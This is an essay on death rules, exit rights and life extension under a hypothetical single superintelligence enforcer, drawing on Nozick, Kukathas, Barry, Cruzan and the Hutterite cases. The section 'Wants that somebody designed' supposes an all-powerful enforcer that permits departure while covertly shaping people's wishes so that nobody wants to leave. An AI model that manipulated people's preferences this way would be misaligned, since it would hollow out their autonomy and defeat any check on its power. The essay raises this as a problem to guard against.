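# Community rules on dying and the right to leave under a single superintelligence

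## Rules about dying, the right to leave, and a single superintelligence

Communities already have different rules about death. Some countries let doctors help patients die, while others punish it. Some faiths refuse particular treatments, and the legal test for when a life has ended varies by place. A community's *death rule* is its rule on whether, when and how its members may, must or must not die.

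Two technologies that do not yet exist would make community rules on dying and leaving matter more. *Life extension* means medicine that stops or reverses ageing, so that life has no natural limit. A community could then permit, forbid or require ageing and dying. A *superintelligence* is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in every field. A single superintelligence with no rival could enforce rules everywhere, and it might use that power to keep the peace between communities with opposite rules on dying. Hardly anyone has written about this exact arrangement, but much of the large literature on groups whose rules harm some of their own members applies to it, as does much of the case law on patients whose wishes nobody can establish.

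In one imagined family in that world, the parents joined a community that refuses life extension when they were adults, and they mean to die of old age. Their son, who is twenty-six and grew up there, wants to live on, but everything he owns and nearly everyone he knows is inside the community. Their daughter is nine, and nobody has asked her what she wants. May the community keep its rule at all? Who decides which rule binds each of these four people? And how much is a right to leave worth to the son or the daughter if a mistake ends in death?

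### Four kinds of death rule

Some communities would let a member die on request. The present-day form is *assisted dying*, a lawful, medically supervised death at the person's request, and a future community might drop any requirement of illness. Members who dislike this rule can choose not to ask, so few would need to leave for their own sake. The rule is dangerous for a member who asks under pressure or during a bad year.

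Other communities would forbid dying. Members would have to accept treatment, and with life extension that duty would never end. In these communities, the person who wants to leave is the one who wants to die. *Short Essays on Life and Death*, which argues that each person should choose their own lifespan, calls people in this position "obligate immortals".

A community that refuses life extension, like the family's, lets its members age and die. It need not kill anyone or refuse ordinary medicine. Dissenters who want the treatment have to get it before they die, and nobody knows when that will be. If the treatment can reverse ageing, a member who leaves at seventy may have lost little by waiting, but one who has a fatal stroke at sixty-nine will have died without it.

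If a community requires its members to die at a set age, they know the deadline and can at least plan for it. But someone has to carry out the deaths, and members can use a right to leave only before that birthday.

Requiring death and forbidding it both override a member's wish outright. Refusing life extension is harder to classify, because nobody in the community acts to end the son's life. They only withhold something that would prolong it. *Short Essays on Life and Death* holds that people need protection from dying against their will, whether the cause is a killer or old age. The son wants to live, so by that test it makes little difference whether the community kills him or withholds life extension.

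### What binds a person to a rule

A rule about dying can apply to a person through residence, membership or declaration. A rule based on residence covers everyone inside a boundary, as most criminal law does, so the son can change which rule applies to him by moving. A rule based on membership still applies to him after he moves, much as a religious duty still binds a believer abroad. It would stop applying only when somebody accepted that he had quit, so it would matter a great deal who had the power to accept this. Under a rule based on declaration, each person states their own wishes in advance, as people now do in a living will, and the parents' refusal of life extension covers only the parents.

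These can conflict, as they did in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Dept. of Health* (1990). Nancy Cruzan lost control of her car in January 1983 and went without oxygen for an estimated 12 to 14 minutes. She survived in a persistent vegetative state, with reflexes but no sign of awareness. About a year before the accident she had told a housemate that she would not want to live as a "vegetable", and her parents asked the hospital to stop feeding her through a tube. Missouri required clear and convincing evidence of the patient's wishes, and the state's highest court found the conversation too unreliable to count. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that decision by five votes to four. It ruled that Missouri, where she was hospitalized, could set this standard of proof and that the Constitution did not oblige the state to let her family decide instead.

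Declaration looks like the fairest of the three because it treats each person individually, but few people declare anything. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who agreed with the majority, cited a 1988 survey in which 56 per cent of respondents had told relatives what they would want in an irreversible coma, while only 15 per cent had filled out a living will. Anyone who hasn't declared falls under a default, which has to come from the place or the group. The default is also the nine-year-old's death rule until someone treats her word as valid.

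### Formal and effective exit

A *formal* right to leave means that nobody may lawfully stop a member from going. A member has *effective exit* if they can actually leave, because they know the option exists, can afford it and have somewhere to go. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas treats the freedom to leave as a member's one fundamental right, and as sufficient protection against a harsh community. Fagan (2006), in *Challenging the Right of Exit ‘Remedy’*, objects that a member can have this right without being able to use it, and describes three constraints that can cause this. A group may prohibit what the member wants, as in one of Fagan's examples, where a member must forgo a medical treatment or face ostracism. A group may allow the choice but threaten to banish whoever makes it. Or the member may lose their sense of who they are by making the choice.

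Fagan's evidence for that last constraint comes from Sawitri Saharso's research on married Hindustani women in the Netherlands. They have the same legal right to divorce as any other wife there, but a woman who uses it to escape abuse can expect to be banished, to disgrace her parents' household, and to lose the role through which she learned to see herself as a grown woman. Fagan concedes that many people leave their communities and thrive, and claims only that the opportunity to do so is very unequal. That is enough to refute the idea that a formal right protects everyone. Something similar could hold the son back. If he was brought up to believe that accepting a natural death makes a person decent, he may be free to leave but unable to recognise himself as the person he would be if he left.

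The *exit costs*, the things a person loses by leaving, would then include:

- family, if his parents will no longer see him;
- property, if the community owns its land and houses in common;
- standing, meaning the trust and reputation he has built up among people who know him;
- faith, or whatever conviction gave the old rule its point;
- time, both the years already spent and those it takes to start again.

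In *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths*, Ben-Porath (2010) points out that people who leave a community also need new skills, new social ties and sometimes a new language to settle elsewhere. Many of the "lost boys" who left or were made to leave the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints, a polygamous American sect, fell into unemployment and substance abuse, which may well have discouraged others from leaving.

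Theorists disagree about how easy it should be to leave a group and who should pay to make it easier. Susan Moller Okin argued in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that the right to leave must override any right of the group. Writers who share that view often want schooling that teaches children to judge for themselves, and property rules that leave each member with the means to go. Ben-Porath thinks such measures can wreck a way of life that other members value. She would instead help leavers join the wider society through "entrance paths" like the services that help immigrants settle. One theorist would make the Hutterites, a Christian group that holds property in common, set aside a few thousand dollars for each leaver. Ben-Porath would have the public pay, since the wider society gains the new member.

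That would suit the son. It does less for his sister, because Ben-Porath deliberately aims the policy at adults and older teenagers. A nine-year-old can wait as far as ageing goes, but there is a risk in what she will or won't have learned by eighteen. The leading legal test of that risk is *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, the 1972 case about Amish parents who kept their children out of high school. *Consenting Adults?* (Mazie 2005) describes how the Amish give their children a year or more free of church strictures from the age of sixteen, with cars, electricity and alcohol within reach. A community that refuses life extension could similarly send its teenagers to live for a while among people who do not age, but a community that requires death can't offer an equivalent trial, because death is irreversible.

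### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Much of the argument about exit rests on the assumption that a member who stays too long in a bad community can still leave later. That is true of a member whom the community wrongly keeps alive, but not of one it wrongly lets die.

The majority in *Cruzan* justified Missouri's standard of proof partly by this asymmetry. Chief Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that a mistaken decision to continue treatment preserves the status quo and might still be put right by advances in medicine, new evidence of the patient's wishes, a change in the law, or the patient's unexpected death. A mistaken decision to withdraw treatment "is not susceptible of correction". A state may therefore put more of the risk of error on those who want to stop treatment. In this case new evidence did emerge, and the Missouri courts eventually found it sufficient and honoured the family's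 request, according to EBSCO's reference article *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Department of Health*.

Justice William Brennan wrote in dissent that, from the patient's point of view, "an erroneous decision in either direction is irrevocable". A patient kept alive unwillingly remains in a degraded state while the family suffers and the memory the patient leaves behind grows more distorted. Letting the patient die later reverses none of this. Brennan also argued that tube feeding is the status quo only if the state has already chosen to let hospitals continue it over the family's protests. O'Connor, who voted with the majority, wrote that a patient in this position may feel "a captive of the machinery". *Short Essays on Life and Death* goes further than either justice and treats forced living and forced dying as equal violations of a person's authority over their own life. It offers little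 argument for this and refers the reader to the death-with-dignity movement for the case.

Rehnquist's argument from this asymmetry is about which decision to favor when nobody can establish what the patient wants. The U.S. Supreme Court assumed for the purposes of the case that a competent person may refuse even lifesaving food and water. The argument therefore gives a community good reason to require a waiting period when a member asks to die, and to check that the wish is settled, but very little reason to keep refusing an adult who has asked clearly and steadily for ten years.

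Life extension would make both errors worse. A mistaken death would take away an open-ended life instead of a few decades. Medical experts testified that Nancy Cruzan might live another thirty years, but there would be no such limit for a patient wrongly kept alive in a community that has cured ageing and forbids dying. The patient's unexpected death, the last remedy on Rehnquist's list, would also become far less likely. A wrong that can continue for centuries is not obviously smaller than a death. The son's case is clearer, because he can stop the treatment if he accepts it and regrets it, provided that his new community lets him, whereas if he refuses it and regrets that on his deathbed, he is probably too late.

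### What a single superintelligence changes

A right to leave requires somewhere to go. Ben-Porath quotes a passage in which Kukathas says the most important condition of any real freedom to leave is a wider society open to people who do, and Fagan asks of the Hindustani wives, "exit into what?" Today there is usually somewhere to go, because a government's power mostly stops at its border, but the power of a single superintelligence would not. The son could leave his parents' community, but every place he might go would be under the same *enforcer*, the power above the communities that keeps peace between them and may protect the right to leave. He could not appeal to a foreign court or take shelter with a rival power.

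A benevolent enforcer might do more for him than any state has done for someone leaving a community. It could tell every member about the right to leave, pay for the journey, restrain anyone who threatened him, and have a home and the treatment ready when he arrived. Robert Nozick's framework for utopia and Scott Alexander's Archipelago, two designs for a world of many voluntary communities, both rely on a central power to protect movement between them.

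The same reach could also make leaving impossible. If the superintelligence enforced a *universal rule* (one that holds in every community) that nobody may die, it would override the *local rules* of communities that permit death on request, refuse life extension or require death at a set age. A person who wanted to die could then never move to a community that allowed it, so it would be false that someone wrongly kept alive can always leave later.

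If the superintelligence instead enforced only the right to leave, all four kinds of community could exist side by side, but it would still have to settle what counts as leaving. It would have to decide whether the son's word is enough or his community must release him first, and whether a request to die counts as leaving a community that forbids death. It would also have to decide whether to impose a waiting period, which could be a month or fifty years, and how old his sister must be before it listens to her. The communities could argue over these points, but no one could act on an answer that the superintelligence declined to honour.

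## Nozick's framework for utopia and Kukathas's reply

The best-known design for many communities under one protecting power comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argues that people differ too much for any one society to be best for all of them. Utopia would have to be a *framework* in which people form whatever communities they like, join any that will have them, and leave when they want to. A central authority would stop communities from invading one another and enforce each person's right to leave. A superintelligent enforcer would have much the same job, although Nozick was not writing about ageing or machines. Several problems he left open become matters of life and death for the imagined family.

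### Worlds that nobody wants to leave

Nozick's argument starts with someone imagining a world to live in and filling it with whatever inhabitants they like. Every rational inhabitant then has the same power, and can either stay or imagine another world and move there. A world is *stable* if no inhabitant can imagine another world that they would rather live in and believe would last. He calls a world that everyone is free to leave an "association", and one that some inhabitants are not allowed to leave an "east-berlin".

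Free departure limits what anyone can impose. If one person imagines a world with himself as absolute monarch, his subjects will leave for a world without him, where they will do better. The same applies to any group that exploits the rest. More generally, a stable association contains no smaller group whose members would all be better off on their own. No association will admit a person who takes more from the others than he gives them. If an association offers someone much less than he contributes, another will offer him more, and he can leave for it. On Nozick's simplest assumptions, each member therefore receives roughly what he contributes.

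Nozick concedes that he has not proved that any stable association exists. If a community of *n* people produces benefits worth *n*² and divides them equally, each member gets *n*, so everyone keeps leaving for a larger community.

The condition on S is hard for a death rule to meet. If a community requires death at seventy, sixty-nine-year-olds who want to live would do better on their own, so they would leave. The community is stable only if its members still want the rule as they approach seventy.

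Bader points out a gap in this test in *The framework for utopia*. The test counts only the people who exist at a given time, so a community can pass it by killing everyone who is dissatisfied. If only the old object to dying at seventy, and the community kills them at that age, nobody who objects is left. Nozick's theory of individual rights, in the earlier parts of the book, does forbid killing people without their consent. But he offers the utopia chapter as an independent argument, and that argument alone does not forbid it. Anyone who judges a community's death rule by the contentment of its members would have to count what the dead members wanted.

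### Wants that somebody designed

A person who could imagine a world with any inhabitants could imagine slaves who want nothing more than to be slaves, and who would never leave even though they were free to. Nozick therefore forbids imagining a world whose description logically implies that its inhabitants most want to live there, or that they most want to live with a certain person and obey him. He also forbids giving the inhabitants a history that the person imagining them knows will cause such wants. Effects that this person doesn't know about are allowed, because he cannot exploit them.

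That limit suits a human founder, who can only guess what a particular childhood will make people want. A superintelligence might be able to predict how almost any school lesson, news story or chance meeting would change a person's wishes. The limit would then forbid nearly everything it arranged, as well as a decision to leave things as they were. A workable version would instead have to forbid the enforcer from choosing an arrangement in order to make people want to stay, to die or to go on living. Anyone else would find it very hard to check that the enforcer had obeyed.

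Without such a ban, the right to leave is worthless. An enforcer that wanted to prevent departures could allow them all and make sure that nobody wished to go. The son would sincerely say that he wanted to grow old like his parents. Bader argues that the utopia chapter cannot rule this out once it is applied to actual communities, because its test is only whether a community fits its members' present wants, however they came to have them. Brainwashing discontented members would therefore pass the test as well as letting them leave would.

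Parents shape their children's wants too, and the son's parents presumably hoped he would come to want what they wanted. But his friends, his reading and his own temperament also shaped his wants, and his parents partly failed. An enforcer that could arrange all of those influences would be much less likely to fail.

### Why actual communities are different

Nozick names four differences between this model and the actual world:

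- People cannot create the companions they want, so there may be too few others who would like to live in the same kind of community.
- Communities affect one another, which leads to disputes and a need for defence.
- It costs something to find out about other communities and to move to them.
- Some communities may keep their members ignorant of the alternatives so that they will stay.

A benevolent enforcer could deal with most of this, but it could do less about a shortage of companions. If only forty people in the world want to live in a village where everyone dies at ninety, the enforcer can find them more neighbours only by making other people want to live there, which the ban forbids.

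If the son stays only because leaving would be too great a burden, his community may look stable even though he thinks another would be better. Bader concludes that stability is evidence of utopia only where nobody uses coercion and moving imposes no burden. This is a problem for Nozick, who identifies the framework with a *minimal state*, one that only protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. A state that also helped people move might come closer to utopia.

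### Staying without obeying the rule

The son might prefer to stay and take the treatment anyway. Nozick thinks a community may refuse him this, although a nation may not. In Nozick's example, a small communist community may refuse to let a member opt out of equal sharing, even if it could easily arrange an exemption, whereas a nation must let people opt out.

Nozick considers whether the difference between a nation and a small community lies in the burden of granting exemptions, or in there being many communities to choose from and few nations, and decides that neither explains it fully. He gives more weight to the fact that members of a small community meet face to face and cannot avoid the nonconformists among them. A citizen may dislike knowing that nonconformists exist somewhere in the country but need not deal with them. A small community can also own its land jointly and set the rules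 for using it.

This is a fair description of what the parents could lose. In a village of three hundred, they would grow old beside a son who stayed twenty-six, and a shared acceptance of ageing would be hard to maintain. But this reason weakens as a community grows. A community of fifty million is not face to face, so by the same reasoning it should let members take the treatment without leaving. An enforcer with authority over everyone would have even less excuse for a universal rule against dying.

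Nozick also accepts a harsh consequence. If nearly everyone wants to live in communist communities and no other kind can survive, a dissenter has to conform. In Nozick's view, nobody has violated the dissenter's rights, because nobody owes him help in living differently. By the same reasoning, if every community refused life extension, the son would die of old age without anyone having violated his rights. He could still complain if someone stopped him from making the treatment himself, but he could not demand that anyone provide it.

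Communities also change after people have settled in them. Nozick grants that "don't join" is a better answer to an unhappy member than "leave", since a long-standing member has friends and years of work to lose. He proposes a clause in the joining contract that obliges the community to compensate members if it departs from an agreed structure, and they could use the money to leave. Someone who joined at thirty and was sixty-five when the community adopted a death age of seventy would badly need that clause.

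Nozick rules out compulsory information programmes and waiting periods meant to correct people's supposed mistakes in choosing communities, which he regards as paternalistic. His ban would stop the enforcer from making a twenty-year-old wait a year before joining a community that will require his death. The ban seems too strict here, because the delay would be a small burden and a mistaken choice could lead to his death.

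### What a leaver owes

Nozick admits that the right to leave needs complicated rules, and he lists problems without solving them. A community may have paid for a member's education on the explicit agreement that he would use his skills there. A member may also have family obligations, or may have committed an offence for which the community wants to punish him. Nozick also asks what a member who leaves may take with him.

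Each of these is worse when a death rule is involved. If a community may hold a member until he has worked off a debt, it may hold him past the date it plans to kill him. If it may keep offenders for punishment, it can make refusing to die an offence and then treat everyone who runs away as a fugitive. An enforcer that wanted to protect the right to leave would have to let people go first and settle their debts later. With life extension, a leaver would have plenty of time to pay. But someone who leaves to die elsewhere, because his community forbids death, would not have that time, so the community has a better case for asking for payment before he goes.

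On children, Nozick says only that someone must make sure they learn about the alternatives in the world, and that a home community may not want its young people to hear about a place a hundred miles away with great sexual freedom. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he never tried to develop the book's views further and never replied to their many critics.

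### Contracts to die and contracts never to die

Nozick believes that a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery, and would also let him bind himself never to do so. Earlier in the book, he rejects John Locke's view that nobody can authorise his own killing because nobody has a right to commit suicide. He holds that a person may do anything to himself, or allow another to do it, unless he has taken on an obligation to someone else not to.

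Together, these views seem to permit both kinds of contract about death. A twenty-year-old could agree that his community will kill him at seventy. He could also promise his community that he will never die. That promise would create the kind of obligation that Nozick makes an exception for, so the community could then stop him from killing himself.

But agreeing to something is different from being unable to withdraw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses boxing as an example of how people waive their rights, since each boxer gives up the right not to be hit by the other. A boxer can still stop partway through, even if he agreed to twelve rounds, and his opponent may not go on hitting him. A contract to die is meant to remove the option to stop. If the man still wants to die at seventy, his consent on the day is sufficient. The contract makes a difference only if he has changed his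 mind, so enforcing it means killing someone who wants to live.

The best argument for enforcing a member's promise to die at seventy is that backing out wrongs the other members. Those who died last year may have done so believing that everyone would take their turn. Still, courts commonly answer a broken promise with compensation, and they are reluctant to force anyone to perform a personal service. The community could instead take his property and expel him.

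A promise never to die faces a different objection, one John Stuart Mill raised against selling oneself into slavery in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that someone who does this gives up all later use of his freedom, and so defeats the purpose of letting him choose. A slave contract ends when the slave dies, but with life extension a promise never to die might never end, and the person who made it at twenty could know almost nothing about being four hundred.

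Bader shows that Nozick's book supports two opposite answers on whether a community may hold someone to a contract to remain. Under the book's theory of rights, it may, and the force it uses does not count as coercion. Under the argument about utopia, that force does count as coercion, and earlier promises are irrelevant once the person wants to leave. The second answer is clearly safer for a contract to die, because a man the enforcer wrongly releases can pay compensation for breaking his promise, while a man it wrongly holds to the contract dies. Releasing someone from a promise never to die can also lead to a mistaken death, which again justifies a waiting period but not holding the person for ever.

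Nozick adds in a parenthesis that if everyone contracts out of the framework, it will not operate until "the next generation" comes of age. He could rely on this because people die and children replace them. If nobody died and one child were born each year for every thousand people, fewer than a tenth of the population after a century would have been born since the contracts. Those people would be legally free, but nearly everyone they might live with would already be bound. It would take nearly seven hundred years for people born since the contracts to become half the population. The contracts could also forbid having children, in which case the framework would never operate again.

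So the choices people made over a few decades, when life extension was new and nobody knew what a very long life was like, could settle the rules for as long as those people lived. Communities whose members still died would probably go on having children, and most newly free adults might come from them. The enforcer could provide another way out by refusing to enforce any contract about life or death for more than, say, twenty years unless the person renewed it. Nozick would probably call that paternalistic, but death used to limit how long such contracts could bind someone, and the rule would only replace that limit.

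### Kukathas against a central power

Chandran Kukathas relies on the freedom to leave to protect members of a community, but he distrusts any central power that would enforce that freedom. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he describes a free society as a society of societies that no single authority creates or controls. In *E pluribus plurum, or, how to fail to get to utopia* (2012), he disputes the claim that Nozick's framework is equivalent to a minimal state. He thinks the utopia Nozick wants is possible only without a state.

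*Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, a critical review by the libertarian writer Mark Friedman on Natural Rights Libertarian, sets out Kukathas's objections. Kukathas argues that even a minimal state has to raise taxes, which may destroy communities that produce little surplus. Once the state guarantees a right to leave, it also has to decide how easy leaving should be, and a bad decision could prevent good communities from forming or lasting. He also argues that the state will never be merely a framework, since it will offer people its own way of life and have the power to restructure society to suit itself.

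Friedman replies that Nozick was defending an ideal. If people who respected one another's rights would move from anarchy to a minimal state by voluntary steps, the bad record of actual states does not count against that ideal. He adds that anarchy is violent and chaotic where it exists today.

A superintelligence might need to take very little from anyone, so the objection about taxes could largely disappear. If people could build it to have no interests beyond keeping the framework going, the charge that it would remake society for its own benefit might not apply either, though they would need good evidence that they had succeeded. Friedman's defence, however, depends on how the power arose. A superintelligence that outgrew its rivals would not have arisen through the voluntary steps that are supposed to make a minimal state legitimate. Nozick also relies on the existing literature on federations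 and on checks and balances for ways to control his central authority, and that literature is little help when one system has no rival.

The objection about how easy leaving should be applies whatever the enforcer's motives. Even a perfectly benevolent enforcer has to decide whether the son may leave tonight or must give a month's notice, and whether to pay for his treatment. If it pays for everything, communities that demand a lot of their members may lose most of them, but if it pays for nothing, some members will die because they could not afford to leave.

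### Barry on the price of leaving

The British political theorist Brian Barry wanted the state to take sides on this. *Debates in Contemporary Political Philosophy* (Matravers and Pike, 2003) reprints a chapter in which he argues that a group may have illiberal rules as long as it enforces them only by expulsion. A church may tell its members what to read and may treat men and women unequally, but members must be free to disobey without any penalty other than expulsion. Members who leave or are expelled must not suffer what Barry calls "gratuitous losses".

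Barry also insists on effective exit. He draws a comparison with the Peace of Augsburg, the 1555 settlement that let German princes choose the religion of their territories. Subjects who rejected the prince's religion had a right to emigrate, but they first had to pay their debts to him, and some could not. He thinks modern defenders of the right to leave often praise it without asking whether people can exercise it.

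Barry quotes and agrees with Kukathas's view that a state governed by liberal justice cannot accept deep cultural diversity. He says liberalism is right not to accept it, because a state that left groups alone, or lent them its power, would abandon the individuals it exists to protect. Green (1998) also argues against Kukathas in *Rights of Exit*. He accepts that people can take large risks freely, but says this does not show that leaving a group is so much less risky than leaving a state as to make other rights unnecessary for members.

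If the enforcer adopted Barry's rule, two of the four kinds of community would change greatly. One that requires death at seventy could expel a member who refused but could not kill him, so its rule would become "die or leave". One that forbids death could still expel a member who wanted to die, but it could not stop him from leaving. The other two could continue much as before. This arrangement is better than enforcing contracts exactly as written because it respects what the member wants at the time.

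This does depend on members being able to survive expulsion. If only one community makes the life-extending treatment, a member it expels will eventually die without it. The enforcer would have to make sure that he could get the treatment elsewhere, which is far more than a minimal state would do.

### Hofer v. Hofer

*Hofer v. Hofer* (1970) shows how hard it is to say which losses are gratuitous. Green reports that two members of a property-sharing Hutterite colony sued for a share of its assets after it expelled them. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected their claim and upheld the group's religious autonomy.

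A tax case five years later shows how little a member owns. In *Wipf v. The Queen* (1975), the Court of Appeal held that Hutterites owed income tax only on the subsistence their colony gave them, not on a proportionate share of its profits. A man who leaves after working on a colony for forty years has had food and a home, but he has no savings to take with him.

The colony can argue that this loss is part of what common ownership means. If everyone who left took a share, a few departures could force the colony to sell land that the remaining members depend on. But people born in a colony have worked for it all their lives without comparing its terms with any others, and the prospect of leaving with nothing gives them a strong reason to obey. The proposal to have colonies set aside a few thousand dollars for each leaver is meant to address both points. The money would support someone for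 the first few months, though it would not cover forty years of work.

How much the son loses by leaving without a share depends on the price of the treatment. If it is free, he can leave with nothing and have centuries to earn his living again. If it costs more than a penniless man can raise, a court that denied him a share would in effect have decided that he should die of old age. A community that requires death would have an even worse incentive, since it would keep the property of members who died on time and of those who fled.

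### Can an all-powerful enforcer abstain?

Kukathas's remedy, a world with no central power, is not available once a single superintelligence exists. The closest alternative would be an enforcer that stayed out of communities' affairs. Courts have tried to stay out of religious disputes, and the Hutterite cases suggest how far an enforcer can do so.

In the late 1980s, Hutterite elders in Manitoba expelled a man named Hofer and several of his relatives, who refused to go. The pacifist church asked a secular court to enforce the expulsion, a step that Christianity Today's *Hutterites Use Courts against Dissident* (1990) calls unprecedented. A judge upheld the church's procedure and ordered the family to leave. They won permission to stay until their appeal but had to keep away from several buildings, including the dining hall. In the Supreme Court of Canada, the colony sought an order that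 they leave its land permanently and return all its property.

The judges could not remain neutral by doing nothing, because the dissidents would then have kept their homes. Alexi's *the courts may not intervene in religious matters* reports the majority's reasoning that courts should keep out of strictly doctrinal questions but will act when civil or property rights are at stake. The majority found for the dissidents in 1992 because the colony had not given them a fair chance to answer. But two years later, Church Law & Tax (1995) reports, a federal court in the United States declined to hear a property dispute between a colony and its members because it would have had to examine religious doctrine, which left the property with whoever already held it.

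An enforcer that abstains therefore favours whoever is in control at the time. In a community that forbids death, this may be the staff of a locked ward, and in one that requires it, the people who carry out the killings. The son is better off because nobody needs to do anything to him, and he can still try to walk away if the enforcer does not intervene.

A Canadian court that abstains also leaves other people able to act. A sympathetic relative can send money, a newspaper can take up the case, and a legislature can change the law. A single superintelligence that abstained would be choosing to let the elders decide, even if it were not to blame for the result. It would know how the dispute would probably end and could change the outcome with almost no effort. This need not make it as guilty as the person who does the killing. Many people think that failing to prevent a death is less bad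 than causing one, and Nozick's rights are mainly rights against what others do.

At most, the superintelligence could avoid judging each case on its merits by announcing one narrow rule, for example that nobody may use force against a person who says they are leaving, and applying it to everyone. It would still have to decide what counts as force and what counts as leaving. So would UniGov, the central government in Scott Alexander's Archipelago.

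### Suing over an upbringing

Children make any narrow rule hard to defend, since they cannot leave by themselves and may never learn that they could. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Nozick’s Utopia and the Problem of Children* suggests protecting them with very little government. Instead of passing laws on schooling, the state would let adults who had received a seriously inadequate education sue their parents or community leaders for damages. Parents would have a reason to teach their children properly, the state would act only where somebody claimed an actual harm, and a court could consider the circumstances of the particular child. Natural Rights Libertarian expects such cases to be rare, because a community has to trade to live, and trade requires skills and brings in outside news.

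This might work reasonably well for the daughter, since ageing will not kill her before she can sue. If she wins, the money could pay for the education she missed, and with the treatment she would have time to use it. But she would have to know that something was missing. Parents who kept their children completely ignorant of life extension would be less likely to be sued than parents who told them a little, when they should be more likely to be. Joel Feinberg and Susan Moller Okin, who both wrote about *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, wanted protection to begin during childhood.

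The proposal fails altogether for a child who dies. If her parents refuse an ordinary treatment that would have saved her at nine, she never becomes the adult who could sue them. Her parents would normally bring the claim over her death, but here they would be the defendants. The threat of damages is therefore weakest when refusing treatment would kill the child, and no payment could make up for her death anyway.

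In a footnote, Natural Rights Libertarian suggests that someone else, such as another relative, might sue on a child's behalf, although this would raise complications. An aunt who sued after the child's death might deter other parents, but to save the child she would have to ask a court beforehand to order doctors to treat the child. The state would then be overruling the parents in advance, which the proposal was meant to avoid. Barry sees nothing specifically liberal about such an order. He argues that any state with a duty to protect its inhabitants from death should step in when parents withhold life-saving treatment from a child.

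## Scott Alexander's Archipelago

In June 2014 the American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander published an essay describing a design that resembles Nozick's but gives the central government a fuller set of rules. Slate Star Codex Abridged's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) reprints the essay. Alexander says how quickly a member can leave, who must admit them and what children have to learn. He doesn't discuss rules on dying, but these details are enough to work out how long such a rule could hold anyone.

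Alexander begins with the liberal principle that people may do as they like unless they harm others. The principle is clear when harm means violence or theft, but less clear when harm is indirect. A cigarette billboard, for example, leads more people to smoke and get cancer, and when Alexander was on a diet, he could not walk past the free doughnuts that colleagues left in the doctors' lounge. But if a government may forbid whatever does indirect harm, every group can argue endlessly that its neighbours' way of life is harmful. Alexander would therefore let people who want different surroundings live apart.

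A community has a fairly good reason to forbid dying. A man who has twice been suicidal might want to live where nobody offers an assisted death, so that he isn't tempted by one. He can value the ban even though he is free to leave.

### UniGov's rules

In Alexander's story, a wizard reveals an unknown archipelago and gives a ship to any group of like-minded people large enough to start a self-sustaining colony. Most colonies have a charter, which states their ideals and asks only people who share them to come. It also sets up a government, which could be anything from an absolute monarchy to a direct democracy. The wizard then brings the communities together under a united government, UniGov, which has these rules:

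- No community may make war on another. Each contributes to a common military that stops invasions.
- No community may do serious harm across its borders, for example by emitting carbon that threatens the others.
- Each community decides how much outside information it wants, and nobody may send it more. Alexander calls the unwanted material "memetic contamination".
- Anyone who wants to leave can ask at a UniGov embassy for a free ticket and fly out the next day. If a community blocks the way, threatens the leaver's family or uses even slight coercion, UniGov burns its city.
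- Every child takes a class, taught by a UniGov representative, about the other communities, the world in general and how to ask for a ticket. UniGov also enforces strict laws on child-rearing.
- UniGov governs the capital as a neutral place to live and admits everyone who wants to come. Other communities may turn people away.
- People who move in order to exploit a community may have to pay extra tax. Alexander's example is parents who use one community's expensive schools and then go home to avoid paying for anyone else's children.

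*Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates* describes UniGov as a body with one narrow task, protecting the right to leave, and compares it to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Alexander's list of UniGov's tasks is much longer. The capital and the children's class also require UniGov to take positions on how people live and die.

### How free exit turns a ban on dying into a delay

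Suppose a fifty-year-old woman wants to die and lives in a community that forbids it. On Monday she asks for a ticket at the embassy, and on Tuesday she lands in a community that lets people die on request after a 90-day waiting period. She can die 91 days after asking for the ticket. If her own community had the same rule, she would have waited 90 days, so the ban delays her death by one day.

Only the community that receives her imposes the 90-day wait. If another community had no waiting period, she could go there and die immediately. People in a hurry would choose that community, so the shortest waiting period anywhere would in effect apply to everyone. A community that forbids dying to protect its members from choosing death during a bad week would depend on the least careful community in the world for that protection. UniGov could prevent this by setting a minimum waiting period everywhere,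 but that would be a universal rule about death, and Alexander's list has no such rule. The woman's community might complain that immediate deaths in another community count as harm across a border, but Alexander hoped to avoid such arguments about indirect harm.

She also needs somewhere that will admit her. A community that permits death on request may not want strangers who come only to die, and it has the right to refuse them. If it does, she falls under the capital's death rule. Alexander describes the capital as inoffensive, which is possible for rules on films or diet but hardly for rules on death, since each of the four kinds would appal someone. If the capital also forbids dying and no other community will admit her, she is banned from dying for as long as she lives, which could be for ever with life extension. She could ask for a ship and found her own community, but people who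 want to die would struggle to keep a colony going. Free exit therefore turns a ban on dying into a delay only if at least one community both permits death and admits outsiders.

Even then, the ban has its full effect on people who won't leave their families. The woman may have a husband and two children who accept the community's rule. To die, she would have to spend her last 90 days among strangers. Her family could take free tickets too, but the other community would have to let them in, and their own would have to let them back afterwards. If she can't bear to go without them, she will stay alive unwillingly, even with an embassy at the end of her street.

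Alexander admits near the end of the essay that property, friends, family and jobs keep people where they are. Americans can move to Canada or to any of fifty states with quite different policies, but his impression, for which he gives no figures, is that hardly any do so for political reasons. People might move more readily over their own death than over a tax rate, but the woman would still have the same ties to her family.

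Her family can also use those ties to pressure her. Her husband might beg her to stay or tell her that the children will never forgive her. UniGov can hardly burn a city over that, so it would have to tolerate some of the pressure that the rule against coercion seems to forbid. And a patient who can't communicate, like Nancy Cruzan, will never reach the embassy.

Alexander hopes that the threat of departures will make communities treat their members better. A factory owner whose workers can all fly to a better factory has to offer them more. The threat works less well here, because the community loses the woman whether she dies abroad or at home. It has a reason to relax the ban only if other people would leave with her, or would refuse to join a place that might separate them from someone they love.

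### Sixty-two years, and then nothing

If a community requires its members to die at 80, a member who becomes free to leave at 18 has 62 years to do so before death permanently ends the option.

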